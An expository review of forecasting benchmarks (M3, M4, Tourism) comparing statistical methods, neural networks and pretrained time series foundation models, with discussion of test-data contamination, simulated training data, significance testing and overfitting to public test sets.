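| DeepAR (recurrent) | 11.25 | 12.71 | 9,064 |
| Feed-forward | 11.51 | 13.37 | 1,370 |
| Transformer | 11.36 | 13.42 | 1,374 |
| WaveNet (convolutional) | 11.51 | 13.96 | 8,872 |
| Median of all 200 networks | 10.41 | 12.27 | 20,680 |

This time, the median of all 200 networks beat the statistical median, by 5% on the monthly series and 6% on all of M3. Its lead on the monthly series was smaller when measured by MASE (0.86 against 0.88). Each type of network on its own was worse than the statistical median on the monthly series, and only DeepAR was better on all of M3.

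The biggest change since 2018 was probably the switch from local training, on one series at a time, to global training, on the whole dataset. The 2018 LSTM was trained locally, and its one-month-ahead error was 36% higher than Naive2's. DeepAR uses the same or similar units but is trained globally, and its one-month-ahead error was 24% lower than Naive2's. The two figures cover different test months, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

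Global training isn't enough, though. A linear regression trained on all the series together had an sMAPE of 16.99, worse than Naive2's 15.46. It did reasonably well on yearly series but very badly on quarterly and monthly ones, which are seasonal.

#### Accuracy at different horizons

On the monthly series, the median of the 200 networks was 8% less accurate than the statistical median one month ahead, became more accurate at four months ahead, and was 8% more accurate at 18 months ahead.

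Makridakis and colleagues attribute this to the error each method minimises. Exponential smoothing and ARIMA are fitted to forecast one step ahead, while these networks are trained to forecast the whole horizon. To test the explanation, they fitted Holt's method both ways. The version fitted to all 18 months was worse at short horizons and better at long ones, as they expected. Part of the networks' advantage at long horizons may therefore come from training on the whole horizon, and statistical methods can be fitted that way too.

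#### Cost and robustness

The 200 networks took more than 14 days of computing for the 1,045 series, about 265 times as long as the statistical median. The search for good settings took another 7,289 hours, or about ten months. About 75 networks would have given similar accuracy with a third of the training computation. A median of just DeepAR and the feed-forward networks scored 12.25 on all of M3, marginally better than the full set, though nobody could have been sure to pick that pair beforehand.

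The researchers also averaged the results over two test periods, and the networks again scored better, at 12.60 against 13.50. This is weaker support than it looks, because the researchers appear to have chosen the networks' settings on the earlier period. Unless they repeated that search, the networks had an advantage there.

Newer statistical methods have also narrowed the gap with neural networks. Averaging the published scores by frequency, with every series counted equally, gives an sMAPE of about 11.96 for the 200 networks, 12.13 for N-BEATS, 12.29 for the Bayesian smoothing models of 2023 and 12.76 for the original Theta entry. The Bayesian models are local, meaning they fit each series separately, and they achieve more than half of the networks' improvement over Theta.

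### Papers of 2025 and 2026

Recent papers that train networks on these datasets often do so to compare ways of building or training a network, and they change the test to suit that purpose. In *Forking-Sequences*, Potosnak, Wolff and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 16 datasets from the first M competition, M3, M4 and Tourism. Their networks learn to forecast from every date in a series at once, rather than from one stretch at a time as is usual. The median improvement over the usual training was 49% for LSTMs and 6% for the newest type of network they tried. These figures are for a measure of the whole forecast distribution, so they don't show how the networks would rank against N-BEATS or Smyl.

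*Continuous Horizon Forecasting* uses the same 16 datasets and includes standard statistical methods. It tests 16 networks, which combine four architectures with four ways of forecasting several steps ahead. For some of the datasets, the table gives the best network's error relative to a naive forecast.

| Dataset | Best of 16 networks | Automatic exponential smoothing | Automatic ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
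| M3 quarterly | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| M3 monthly | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| M4 yearly | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| M4 quarterly | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| M4 hourly | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Tourism yearly | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| Tourism monthly | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The networks lead on M3 and M4, but exponential smoothing is slightly better on the yearly Tourism data and much better on the monthly data. This is despite the advantage the networks get from having the best of 16 picked after the results are known. Tourism has only 366 monthly series, with long histories and strong seasonality, which suits a local method.

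These scores are not comparable with the competition results. The test covers the last two horizons of each series instead of one, with forecasts from several origins. The score is the method's average root mean squared error, in the original units of the series, divided by the same average for the naive forecast, so a few big destinations could determine the Tourism result.

The paper also reverses a 2018 finding that networks forecast several months ahead best when they feed their forecasts back in as data. In the new tests, this method did worse than a network that learns the forecast as a continuous function of the horizon in 58 of 64 comparisons, by 19% on average. The results probably differ because the 2018 networks were local and the new ones are global.

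The older results are still the more useful comparisons for a new network scored on the original test sets. N-BEATS scored an OWA of 0.793 to 0.795 on M4 and a MAPE of about 18.5 on Tourism, and the 2022 ensemble scored an sMAPE of about 12.3 on M3.

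## Pretrained forecasting models and test data they have already seen

N-BEATS could forecast M3 well after training only on M4. Developers of pretrained forecasting models, also called time series foundation models, extend this idea by training one large network on many collections and releasing it for use on any series without further training. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes the change as a move from transfer within one frequency to training on diverse series. The training collections often include M4, and sometimes M3 and Tourism, which makes it hard to use them to test these models.

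### How a pretrained model makes a forecast

Google's TimesFM is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, but it reads stretches of numbers instead of words. Das, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting*, describe how it works:

1. **Cut the history into patches.** A patch is 32 consecutive values, so the museum's 36 months fill one patch and part of a second. The model first rescales the values, using the mean and standard deviation of the first patch.
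2. **Relate the patches to each other.** The network turns each patch into a list of numbers and combines it with information from all earlier patches.
3. **Forecast the next 128 values at once.** The museum needs only the first three. For a longer horizon, the model adds its own forecasts to the history and repeats the process.

During training, the network makes a forecast after every patch of 32 values. It uses values 1 to 32 to forecast 33 to 160, then values 1 to 64 to forecast 65 to 192, and so on. After training, its 200 million parameters stay fixed. Most of the training data are counts of Wikipedia page views.

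Amazon's Chronos treats a series as text. It divides the values by their mean and rounds each result to one of about 4,000 equally spaced levels between −15 and 15, which form the model's vocabulary. If the museum averages 80 thousand visitors a month, December's 72 thousand is scaled to 0.9, and neighbouring levels are about 590 visitors apart. A language model then estimates the probability of each level for the next month, draws one at random and does the same for each later month. Repeating the whole process gives a range of possible forecasts. *Chronos* (2024) points out that the training loss ignores the order of the levels, so the model has to learn from the data that level 500 is close to level 501.

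Moirai, another transformer, learns by filling in hidden parts of series and can forecast several related series together. *Loss-Guided Pretraining Data Selection for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) still uses these three models as its first examples of the main designs.

M3, M4 and Tourism are well suited to zero-shot tests of pretrained forecasting models, but only if the models have not trained on the test data. The benchmarks contain over 104,000 series, most of them short, and patterns learned elsewhere should help most when a series has only 20 values of its own. They also have published scores for dozens of older methods. Chatigny and colleagues trained a network on M4, then tested it on M3 for new series from familiar subjects and on Tourism for an unfamiliar subject.

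### Which models trained on which series

Contamination is most serious when the training data include M4's test values, because the model can in principle reproduce them. If the data include only M4's training part, the model has the same information as the competition's entrants, so the comparison is fair but the forecasts are not zero-shot. Contamination through related public series is harder to trace. A model trained on web traffic from 2012 to 2023 has data from long after M3's forecast origins, and another collection may contain an M4 series under a different name. This resembles the leakage between series within M4, but on a larger scale.

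The table shows what the developers' own papers imply about the three original models.

| Series | TimesFM (2023) | Chronos (2024) | Moirai (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 yearly, quarterly | None | None | Training and test parts |
| M3 monthly, other | None | None | Training part |
| M4 yearly | Training and test parts | At most the training part | Training and test parts |
| M4 quarterly | Training part | At most the training part | Unclear |
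| M4 monthly, daily, hourly | Training part | At most the training part | Training part |
| M4 weekly | Unclear | At most the training part | Training part |
| Tourism yearly | None | None | Training and test parts |
| Tourism quarterly, monthly | None | None | Training part |

The TimesFM column is partly inferred from the size of the training data. Das and colleagues write that they added all the M4 frequencies, and *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* takes this to mean the full dataset. However, the TimesFM training list gives 10,382,411 monthly values, 864,000 fewer than M4 contains. The difference is exactly 18 months for each of the 48,000 series, so the monthly test values seem to be missing. The quarterly, daily and hourly counts fall short in the same way. The yearly count works out at 37 values per series, which is the average length with the test values included; without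 them, the average is 31. The list omits M4's weekly series, although the text says that all frequencies were added. TimesFM was therefore probably trained on M4's yearly test values but not on most of the others.

*Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers* (2024), the Moirai paper, explains why the model's developers kept some datasets whole. They normally removed the last horizon of each series, but this would have left some yearly and quarterly series shorter than the model's minimum of 16 values. The paper lists M4's quarterly series among the datasets kept whole, but the number of values it reports for them matches the training part alone.

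New versions of a model can have different training data. TimesFM-3, which Google announced in August 2026, has about 330 million parameters. According to *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), its developers trained it on more than a trillion values, including the pretraining collection of GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark. GIFT-Eval tests models on M4 but not on M3 or Tourism, and its compilers chose test data that would not overlap with the pretraining collection. The collection should therefore exclude M4, but it may include M3 or Tourism. If so, M4 may be a cleaner test of TimesFM-3 than the other two, which would reverse the situation with the first TimesFM.

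### A comparison without overlapping data

Olivares, Wolff and colleagues (2025), in *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models*, avoided overlap between training and test data by using no public data for training. They trained four types of network on 1.58 billion private series of retail demand, plus some simulated series, and tested them on 15 datasets from the first M competition, M3, M4 (without the hourly series) and Tourism.

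They compared the networks with automatic ARIMA and with an average of four methods: ARIMA, Theta and two kinds of exponential smoothing. The average is a version of Petropoulos and Svetunkov's entry, which came sixth in M4. They also ran released versions of TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, despite the overlap.

The table gives part of their results. Their measure, which they call MASE, divides a method's total error by the seasonal naive forecast's total error on the same test values. A method that scores 1 is therefore no more accurate than seasonal naive, and the scores are not comparable with the competitions' MASE. PatchTST, a transformer that also works with patches, is one of the four networks they trained without overlapping data.

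| | Average of four | ARIMA | PatchTST | TimesFM | Chronos-Bolt | Moirai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 yearly | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| M3 quarterly | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| M3 monthly | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| M4 yearly | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.46 |
| M4 quarterly | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 1.23 |
| M4 monthly | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
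| Tourism yearly | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| Tourism quarterly | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 1.03 | 1.84 |
| Tourism monthly | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.15 |

Olivares and colleagues conclude that the statistical methods beat the pretrained models, excluding TimesFM, by 20% on this measure and by 8.2% on a measure of the whole forecast distribution. Their scores support this for Tourism's seasonal series, where the average of four methods does much better than PatchTST. The scores don't support it for yearly data, where PatchTST beats both statistical methods on all three datasets, or for M4, where PatchTST does better at every frequency shown. The paper's appendix states that no neural method has the lowest score on any dataset, but its table contradicts this.

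The statistical methods do somewhat better on the measure of the whole distribution. The average of four methods beats PatchTST on M4's yearly series (0.115 against 0.121) and nearly ties with it on the monthly ones (0.096 against 0.095). Well-run statistical methods still seem competitive with pretrained models, especially on seasonal series.

The private training data may also have limited the networks' accuracy. Its retail series cover at most about six years, so they contain no long yearly trends. Adding simulated series improved N-BEATS's distribution score by 7%.

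The paper makes a stronger case against how developers report their results. In Moirai's published figures, the model beats exponential smoothing by 94% on M4's hourly series but loses by 77% on Tourism's quarterly series. Swings this large raise doubts about how well Moirai's developers ran the statistical methods. A plain average over datasets can hide these swings, and it gives a dataset with a handful of series as much weight as M4's 48,000 monthly series.

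### Looking for contamination in the scores

Comparing results on M3 and M4 gives a rough test for contamination. The two cover similar subjects with the same horizons, but only M4 is in TimesFM's listed training data. Without contamination, TimesFM's advantage over the average of four methods should be similar on both. In the 2025 study, TimesFM's error is 17% to 25% lower than that average's on M4's yearly, quarterly and monthly series, but between 2% lower and 7% higher on M3's.

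Contamination would produce this pattern, but the evidence has gaps. The advantage is largest on M4's monthly series, for which the developers' 2023 list seems to include only the training part. N-BEATS also trained on that part, and its OWA was only about 6% better than Petropoulos and Svetunkov's original entry. The 25% advantage is on a different measure, but it is still surprisingly large. The released model may have been trained on data that the 2023 list omits.

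The advantage may also depend on how the researchers ran the model. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, which shares many authors with the 2025 study, uses the same measure and averages it across the datasets, weighting each by its number of series. It reports 0.93 for TimesFM, whereas the 2025 scores averaged the same way give about 0.66. ARIMA's score changes much less, from about 0.87 in the 2025 study to 0.84 in the later one. The later average includes the hourly series, but there are too few of them to explain the gap. Until someone identifies the cause, TimesFM's low M4 error in the 2025 study is weak evidence of either skill or contamination.

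Training on test data does not guarantee a good score. Moirai's training data included the test values of all three yearly datasets, yet it did worse than the naive forecast on each. Olivares and colleagues report that Moirai often fails badly unless the user sets the patch size by hand. Large models may also retain little of any one series. M4 makes up less than 0.01% of the values in TimesFM's training data, although the training procedure gives extra weight to the rarer frequencies.

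### Training on simulated series

The most direct way to keep test data out of training is to train only on simulated data. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* presents SarSim0, a program that generates series from random seasonal ARIMA models. Its developers trained several networks on about a billion of these series.

The main difficulty is that ARIMA models with random coefficients often produce series that explode. Consider a simple model in which each value depends on the last two and a random shock $\varepsilon_t$:

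$y_t = \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \phi_2 y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$

SarSim0 doesn't draw $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ directly. It draws two numbers $r_1$ and $r_2$ of size less than 1 and calculates

$\phi_1 = r_1 + r_2 \qquad\qquad \phi_2 = -r_1 r_2$

The effect of a shock after $k$ periods then depends on $r_1^k$ and $r_2^k$, which both shrink towards zero. If $r_1 = 0.9$ and $r_2 = 0.5$, for example, the coefficients are 1.4 and −0.45. A shock of 1 raises the series by 1.51 two periods later, and the effect then fades. If the second coefficient were +0.45, the effect would reach 6.7 after four periods and keep growing.

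The program then accumulates the values, fully or partly, to create trends. It also combines pairs of series so that a slow cycle changes the size of a fast one:

$y_t = (1 + \omega e_t)\,b_t$

Here $b_t$ is the fast series, $e_t$ is the slow series scaled to run from −1 to 1, and $\omega$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $\omega$ is 0.5, the daily cycle in a hotel's bookings could be three times as large at the busiest time of the week as at the quietest. Finally, the program adds irregular noise, including occasional large spikes.

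The next table gives scores over the first M competition, M3, M4 and Tourism together, on the same measure as before. Each dataset counts in proportion to its number of series, so M4 has about 95% of the weight.

| Model | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | Each test series | 0.843 |
| N-BEATS | SarSim0 | 0.869 |
| PatchTST | SarSim0 | 0.877 |
| Chronos-Base | Real and simulated, including M4 | 0.878 |
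| TimesFM | Real and simulated, including M4 | 0.930 |
| Moirai-Large | Real, including all three datasets | 1.027 |
| N-BEATS | KernelSynth | 1.033 |
| TTM-R2 | Real, without the three datasets | 1.118 |

N-BEATS trained only on simulated data did slightly better than Chronos, whose training data included M4, but its error was 3% higher than ARIMA's. The quality of the simulation matters a lot. Chronos's developers built a simulator called KernelSynth, which combines random trends, cycles and smooth curves. N-BEATS had a 19% higher error when trained on KernelSynth's series than when trained on series from another simulator, SarSim0.

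The paper also reports scores of 1.134 for N-BEATS and 1.613 for PatchTST when they are trained on each benchmark dataset's own training data. Both scores are worse than the seasonal naive forecast's, even though the same runs have the lowest errors on the measure of the whole distribution. N-BEATS's original M4 results were much better, so this comparison is poor evidence that simulated data can replace real data.

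Training only on simulated series keeps out test values and any information about what happened after the forecast origin. Developers' knowledge of the benchmarks can still influence how they design the simulator. SarSim0's team compared its output with M4's monthly series and used benchmark scores to test variants of the simulator. They kept the noise step, which helps on GIFT-Eval, even though dropping it improved N-BEATS's score from 0.869 to 0.860. Other changes to the settings made little difference. This suggests that they did not tune the simulator closely to M4, but another team could do so without training on any M4 values.

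### Giving small series equal weight in training

A pretrained model also has to learn from series with very different units. Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026) show in *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* that a common way of handling this lets series with large numbers dominate training. They call this "scale-contaminated" training, but the term does not refer to contamination by test data.

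Most models divide each series by a measure of its scale, $b$, such as its standard deviation. Many then convert the forecast back to the original units before calculating the training error. If $z$ is the scaled actual value and $\hat{z}$ the scaled forecast, the squared error becomes

$(bz - b\hat{z})^2 = b^2 (z - \hat{z})^2$

A series with 10 times the scale therefore has 100 times as much influence on training with squared errors, or 10 times as much with absolute errors. Calculating the error before converting back to the original scale fixes this and requires changing one line of code.

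Stepka and colleagues trained PatchTST and small versions of three recent models both ways. They used GIFT-Eval's pretraining collection and the training parts of several other datasets, including M3, M4 and Tourism. The results are therefore not zero-shot, although the models were not trained on the test values. This table shows the standard MASE, with the result of the usual training in brackets.

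| | Chronos-2 | Moirai 2.0 | TimesFM-2.5 | PatchTST | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 1.61 (1.96) | 1.62 (1.80) | 2.23 (2.57) | 2.04 (4.84) | 1.76 |
| M4 | 1.85 (2.29) | 1.88 (1.99) | 2.66 (3.21) | 2.24 (4.56) | 2.06 |
| Tourism | 2.35 (2.82) | 2.32 (2.56) | 3.82 (4.11) | 2.51 (3.12) | 2.41 |

The change helped every model on every dataset. Each pair of runs had the same data, starting values and learning rate, so the comparison is convincing. The scores are still poor, however. Even with the better training, only two of the four models beat the seasonal naive forecast, and neither matched Theta's MASE of 1.70 on M4. These were short training runs of small models, so they show the effect of the change but are weak evidence about the released versions.

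When Stepka and colleagues trained a separate network for each frequency, the gain was much smaller, averaging about 2%. That makes sense if the problem comes mainly from mixing very different series.

### Benchmark collections and how they handle overlap

Developers now often report results on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark that Taha Aksu and colleagues, including several of Moirai's developers, published in 2024. It covers 23 datasets, including M4 at all six frequencies. It divides each model's score on a dataset by the seasonal naive forecast's score and takes the geometric mean of the ratios. M4's 414 hourly series together therefore count as much as its 48,000 monthly ones.

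M3 and Tourism are still used mainly as part of what researchers call the M-series benchmark, the same 16 datasets as in *Continuous Horizon Forecasting*. The simulation and scale studies also use this benchmark.

GIFT-Eval guards against contamination mainly by providing a separate pretraining collection, which works only if developers add no data that overlap with the test data. Other safeguards rely on labels. In its results, the simulation study marks each model as strictly zero-shot, overlapping with the test data, or fitted to the test datasets. It finds that Moirai's training data include 76% of the evaluation datasets. Chronos's training data include M4 and three other evaluation datasets.

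A yes-or-no label per dataset is too coarse. TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai all get the same label for M4, even though Chronos's developers left the test values out of training while Moirai's included the yearly ones. A more useful label would list the training and test parts separately for each frequency. Labels also depend on what developers disclose, and papers often omit important details. Of the 24 pretrained models that Stepka and colleagues surveyed, only nine had papers that clearly stated whether training measured errors before or after converting the forecasts back.

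### The developers' side

Training a model on M4 helps people who want to forecast next year's sales. Pretrained models are meant to learn from a broad range of data, and public yearly and quarterly series are scarce. M4 is the only source of real yearly or quarterly series in TimesFM's training data, so leaving it out to protect a benchmark would probably make the model worse at forecasting such series.

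Some developers are also open about the overlap. Moirai's team tests the model on the Monash archive, which includes M3, M4 and Tourism, but describes this data as familiar and makes its zero-shot claims about other datasets. *Chronos* reports results for 15 datasets used in training separately from those for 27 that were not, including M3 and Tourism. On the training datasets, the larger Chronos models beat all the alternatives, including networks trained for each dataset. On the others, they did about as well as the best of those networks and clearly better than the statistical methods.

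Familiarity may explain part of that difference, but the two groups also contain different kinds of data. Most of the familiar datasets come from fields such as energy and transport, where data have strong seasonal patterns. A cleaner test would be to train the same model twice, once with M4's training data and once without, and compare the two versions on M4's test values.

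## What a difference in score on these datasets can show

A better score on M3, M4 or Tourism means a method's forecasts came closer to one set of past values. People who compare methods usually want to know whether the method would also do better on other series or in other years. The score can be a poor guide to that, even if the error measure is sound and the method never trained on the test data.

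### Chance and rank tests

Makridakis and Hibon published the M3 results without testing whether the differences between methods could be due to chance. In 2005 Koning and colleagues, including Hibon, compared each method with the best one and with the average of all of them. The first comparison, called multiple comparisons with the best (MCB), uses ranks instead of errors. Researchers rank the methods by accuracy on each series, then average each method's ranks over all the series.

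Here is an invented example with the MASE of three methods on five series:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average MASE | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.28 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.8 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.10 | 2.8 |

Method A has the best average rank but the worst average score because it wins narrowly four times and then makes a large error. Average ranks measure how consistently a method beats the others, and average scores measure the size of the differences.

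The researcher then has to decide how large a gap in average rank could arise by chance. If $k$ methods are equally accurate, every order is equally likely on each series, and the difference between two methods' places has a variance of $k(k+1)/6$. Averaging over $N$ independent series divides this by $N$. In MCB, a method is significantly worse than the best one if its average rank is worse by more than

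$d = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{12N}}$

The factor $q$ grows with the number of methods, because the luckiest of many methods looks better than the luckiest of a few. At the usual 5% level, $q$ is 3.31 for three methods. With five series, $d$ is 1.48, so even the difference between A and C is not significant. With 100 series and the same average ranks, $d$ is 0.33, and A is significantly better than both B and C. For M3's 24 methods and 3,003 series, $d$ is about 0.66 of a place, and for M4's 61 methods and 100,000 series it is about 0.32.

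Koning and colleagues found that some methods were significantly better than others on M3, so the ranking was not just noise. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, conclude from the same study that many of the gaps between entries could be chance. Both can be true, since a test may detect a difference between the top and bottom of a table but not between neighbouring entries.

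M4's organisers used MCB to help decide whom to invite to write for the journal's special issue. The list in the editorial by Petropoulos and Makridakis suggests that the test found no significant difference among the first five entries. Smyl's OWA was 2.6% lower than the fifth entry's, which may mean that much of his lead came from large gains on a minority of series.

Comparing methods by rank keeps a few extreme scores from distorting the result. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared 13 methods on 47 electricity series, one nearly constant series raised the average MASE of two neural networks to around a million. Removing that series did not change the rank results.

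However, a method's rank depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose we add three more methods to the example above, each slightly worse than C on every series but still better than A on series 5. A drops to sixth place on that series, and its average rank becomes 2.0, while B's stays at 1.8. B now leads, although neither A's nor B's forecasts have changed. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) recommends testing a reasonable number of sufficiently different models, partly to avoid spurious findings of significance.

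#### Armstrong's objection

Armstrong (2007), in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting*, argued that researchers should stop using such tests altogether. One of his examples was Koning and colleagues' conclusion that M3 had not proved the benefit of combining forecasts. They had tested whether the combination beat every method in it. M3's organisers had claimed only that it beat the typical method in it, and the combination's error was 4.7% lower than the typical method's. Armstrong also listed 30 earlier comparisons in which the combined forecast's error was 3% to 24% lower than the typical method's, and 12.5% lower on average.

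Armstrong is right about combining forecasts, because forecasters seldom know in advance which method will be best. The two sides also disagreed about error measures. Koning and colleagues found significant agreement among the measures, and Armstrong worried readers would conclude that the choice of measure doesn't matter. Measures can agree overall but still rank the leading methods differently, as Hyndman's rescoring of M3 showed.

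Armstrong recommends replacing significance tests with effect sizes, confidence intervals and replications. This is good advice, since a reader learns more from "2% better, give or take 1%" than from "significantly better". But confidence intervals, like significance tests, usually rely on the assumption that the series are independent.

### Why 100,000 series are a smaller sample than they look

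*N-BEATS* gives a standard error of 0.16 points of sMAPE for the difference between two neural methods on 277 monthly series. If series were independent, the standard error would fall to about 0.012 points on all 48,000 monthly series in M4, and a lead of 0.03 points would be significant.

Economic series are not independent, however. If a recession falls in the test period, a method with flat forecasts will beat a trend-extending method on thousands of series at once. These wins are closer to a single piece of evidence about how the methods handle recessions.

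Suppose the difference between two methods' errors has an average correlation of $\rho$ from one series to another. Then $N$ series are worth only as much as

$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N - 1)\rho}$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.001, M4's 100,000 series are worth about 990. With 0.01, they are worth about 100. Adding more series of the same kind cannot raise the effective number above $1/\rho$.

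The correlation will vary with the methods compared, but Castle and colleagues provide indirect evidence that it matters. They tracked the average one-year-ahead error of several methods as they moved the forecast origin through the last twelve years of each yearly series. If the series were independent, sampling variation should be about six times smaller in M4, which has 23,000 yearly series, than in M3, which has 645. They found similar variation in both, and concluded that M4's rankings could be about as uncertain as M3's. In a similar exercise on 10,000 independent simulated series, the results were much more stable.

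M4's series end on different dates, so one recession cannot fall in every test part, which makes a difference in score more informative. The near-copies that Ingel and colleagues found reduce this benefit, because they add to the number of series without adding evidence.

With small samples, the risk is that readers take "no significant difference" to mean "equally good". Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no difference among their 13 methods on 29 daily exchange rates, and they call this the right answer for such data. They may be right, but with 29 series $d$ is about 3.4 places, and the average ranks ran from 5.9 to 8.8, a spread of only 2.9. The rates also all come from the European Central Bank, so a change in the euro's value would affect most of them together.

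### Moving the forecast origin by one period

M3 and M4 score each method from one forecast origin per series. Castle and colleagues tested how much the results depend on that origin by dropping the last observation of every M3 series and forecasting again from one period earlier. They compared standard Theta, Theta with logarithms, and their own simplified version of Theta with logarithms, which extends the series by half its average past growth and adds a correction based on its latest forecast error.

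| sMAPE on M3 | Yearly | Yearly, one earlier | Quarterly | Quarterly, one earlier | Monthly | Monthly, one earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta with logarithms | 16.00 | 15.91 | 9.15 | 9.26 | 13.57 | 13.22 |
| Simplified version | 16.10 | 15.61 | 9.19 | 9.07 | 13.75 | 13.22 |
| Standard Theta | 16.72 | 17.07 | 9.24 | 9.26 | 13.91 | 13.61 |

On yearly data, Theta with logarithms leads by 0.10 points when forecasting from the original origin and trails by 0.30 from the earlier one, even though five of the six test years are the same. The quarterly order also reverses, and the monthly gap disappears. On yearly MASE, the two versions tie at 2.68 from the original origin, but the simplified version leads from the earlier one, 2.57 to 2.64.

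The larger difference depends less on the origin. Both logarithmic methods beat standard Theta on the yearly series by at least 0.6 points from either one. This suggests treating a gap of a few tenths of a point on M3's yearly data as a tie unless it holds from several origins.

The choice of origin also affected Castle and colleagues' M4 entry. They held back the last part of the competition's training data to test it on during development. Its yearly forecasts then did worse in the competition than they expected, which they attributed partly to the difference between the two test periods.

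The obvious remedy is to test from several origins, as some recent studies do. Retraining the method at each origin takes more computing, which is trivial for Theta but not for an ensemble that needs 13 days of training. The new scores are also not comparable with the published ones, so it makes sense to report the score from the original origin separately.

### Test values that anyone can look up

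M4's editors acknowledged overfitting to M3, which had been heavily used for years. By May 2019, Google Scholar listed 1,334 citations of the M3 paper. Petropoulos calls the competition datasets a "playground" for new ideas and recalls celebrating when Theta's score of 13.85 on the monthly series was finally beaten.

Researchers can tune to the test values without meaning to. Castle and colleagues' rule for deciding when to take logarithms includes a constant, 1.3, which they chose "based on forecast performance". One constant probably matters little, but researchers make many such choices and tend to publish the ones that worked. Spiliotis, Kouloumos and colleagues (2020), in *Are forecasting competitions data representative of the reality?*, point out that a method that does badly on competition data is unlikely to get further attention.

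As a rough calculation, suppose 100 teams each try a variation on a method. None of the variations is truly better than the original, and their M3 scores differ by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, which is about what the standard error in *N-BEATS* would imply for 3,003 independent series. The best variation would then look about 0.13 points better than it is. That is too small to explain N-BEATS's lead of 0.34 points over the previous best M3 score, but it is close to the 0.16 points between N-BEATS and the Bayesian smoothing models of 2023.

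Makridakis and colleagues argued in 2021 that new competitions reduce the problem of overfitting to old datasets, because a method that merely fits those will do badly on new data. M4's test values were new only until they became public in July 2018.

Another safeguard is to predict the results in advance. M4's organisers published their predictions, and *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020) reports that they expected complex machine learning methods to be no more accurate than simple ones. The top two entries proved them wrong, and the result is more convincing because the organisers had predicted otherwise. A researcher working alone can choose all settings on the training part and score the test part once, although readers have to trust that this was done.

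The most practical way to check a good score on one dataset is to see whether the same method, with the same settings, also does well on the others, because tuning to the noise in M3 should not help on Tourism.

### Different tests on the same data

The sMAPE scores that two papers report on M4 can come from different tests. *ModelRadar*, a careful 2025 study by Cerqueira et al., for example, makes several changes to the original rules. It compares 24 methods on 75,797 series, 95% of them from M4.

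| | Original competitions | *ModelRadar* |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly horizon | 18, or 24 for Tourism | 12 |
| Quarterly horizon | 8 | 4 |
| Frequencies | All | Monthly and quarterly |
| Overall score | Separate for each dataset | First M competition, M3, M4 and Tourism together |

Most of the methods have an sMAPE between 5% and 7%. Castle and colleagues' revised M4 method scores 9.9% on the quarterly series and 12.8% on the monthly ones, which averages 11.8% for M4's mix of the two.

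The shorter horizons explain only part of that difference. If errors grow with the square root of the horizon, as they do for a random walk, they would reduce 11.8% to about 9.6%. The rest may come from the formula. Cerqueira et al. print the usual definition of sMAPE, but their software may have used the version that gives half the usual value. Whatever the cause, a reader who compared these scores with M4's published ones would wrongly conclude that errors had halved.

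#### How the ranking changes with the conditions

Within *ModelRadar*, the comparison is fair in the sense that every method faces the same test. The best method overall is NHITS, a neural network built from blocks like those of N-BEATS, followed by automatic exponential smoothing. The order changes when Cerqueira et al. divide the results by horizon or type of series:

| Forecasts | Lowest average sMAPE |
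|---|---|
| All | NHITS |
| One period ahead | Exponential smoothing and Theta |
| Last period (12 months or 4 quarters ahead) | NHITS |
| Stationary series, which vary around a fixed level | Theta |
| The hardest 10% of series | Simple exponential smoothing |

The pattern by horizon agrees with the 2022 comparison on M3, in which neural networks were worse one month ahead and better from four months on. The choice of horizon therefore partly determines which method wins. NHITS would probably have led by more if the horizon had been 18 months, as in M4, instead of 12.

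The result for hard series needs more caution. Cerqueira et al. call a series hard if the seasonal naive forecast has one of the highest errors on it. A forecaster cannot know this until the test period is over, so cannot use it to choose a method. The definition also selects series whose level has moved away from last year's, which simple exponential smoothing can follow but the seasonal naive forecast cannot. NHITS still did best when each method was scored on the worst tenth of its own hard cases, so it seems less prone to extreme failures.

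Cerqueira et al. also counted how often NHITS beat each other method, treating scores within 10% of each other as ties. A substantial share of the series were ties, especially against exponential smoothing. ARIMA did badly, but they had limited its model search to 20 attempts to save time, so this is weak evidence against ARIMA.

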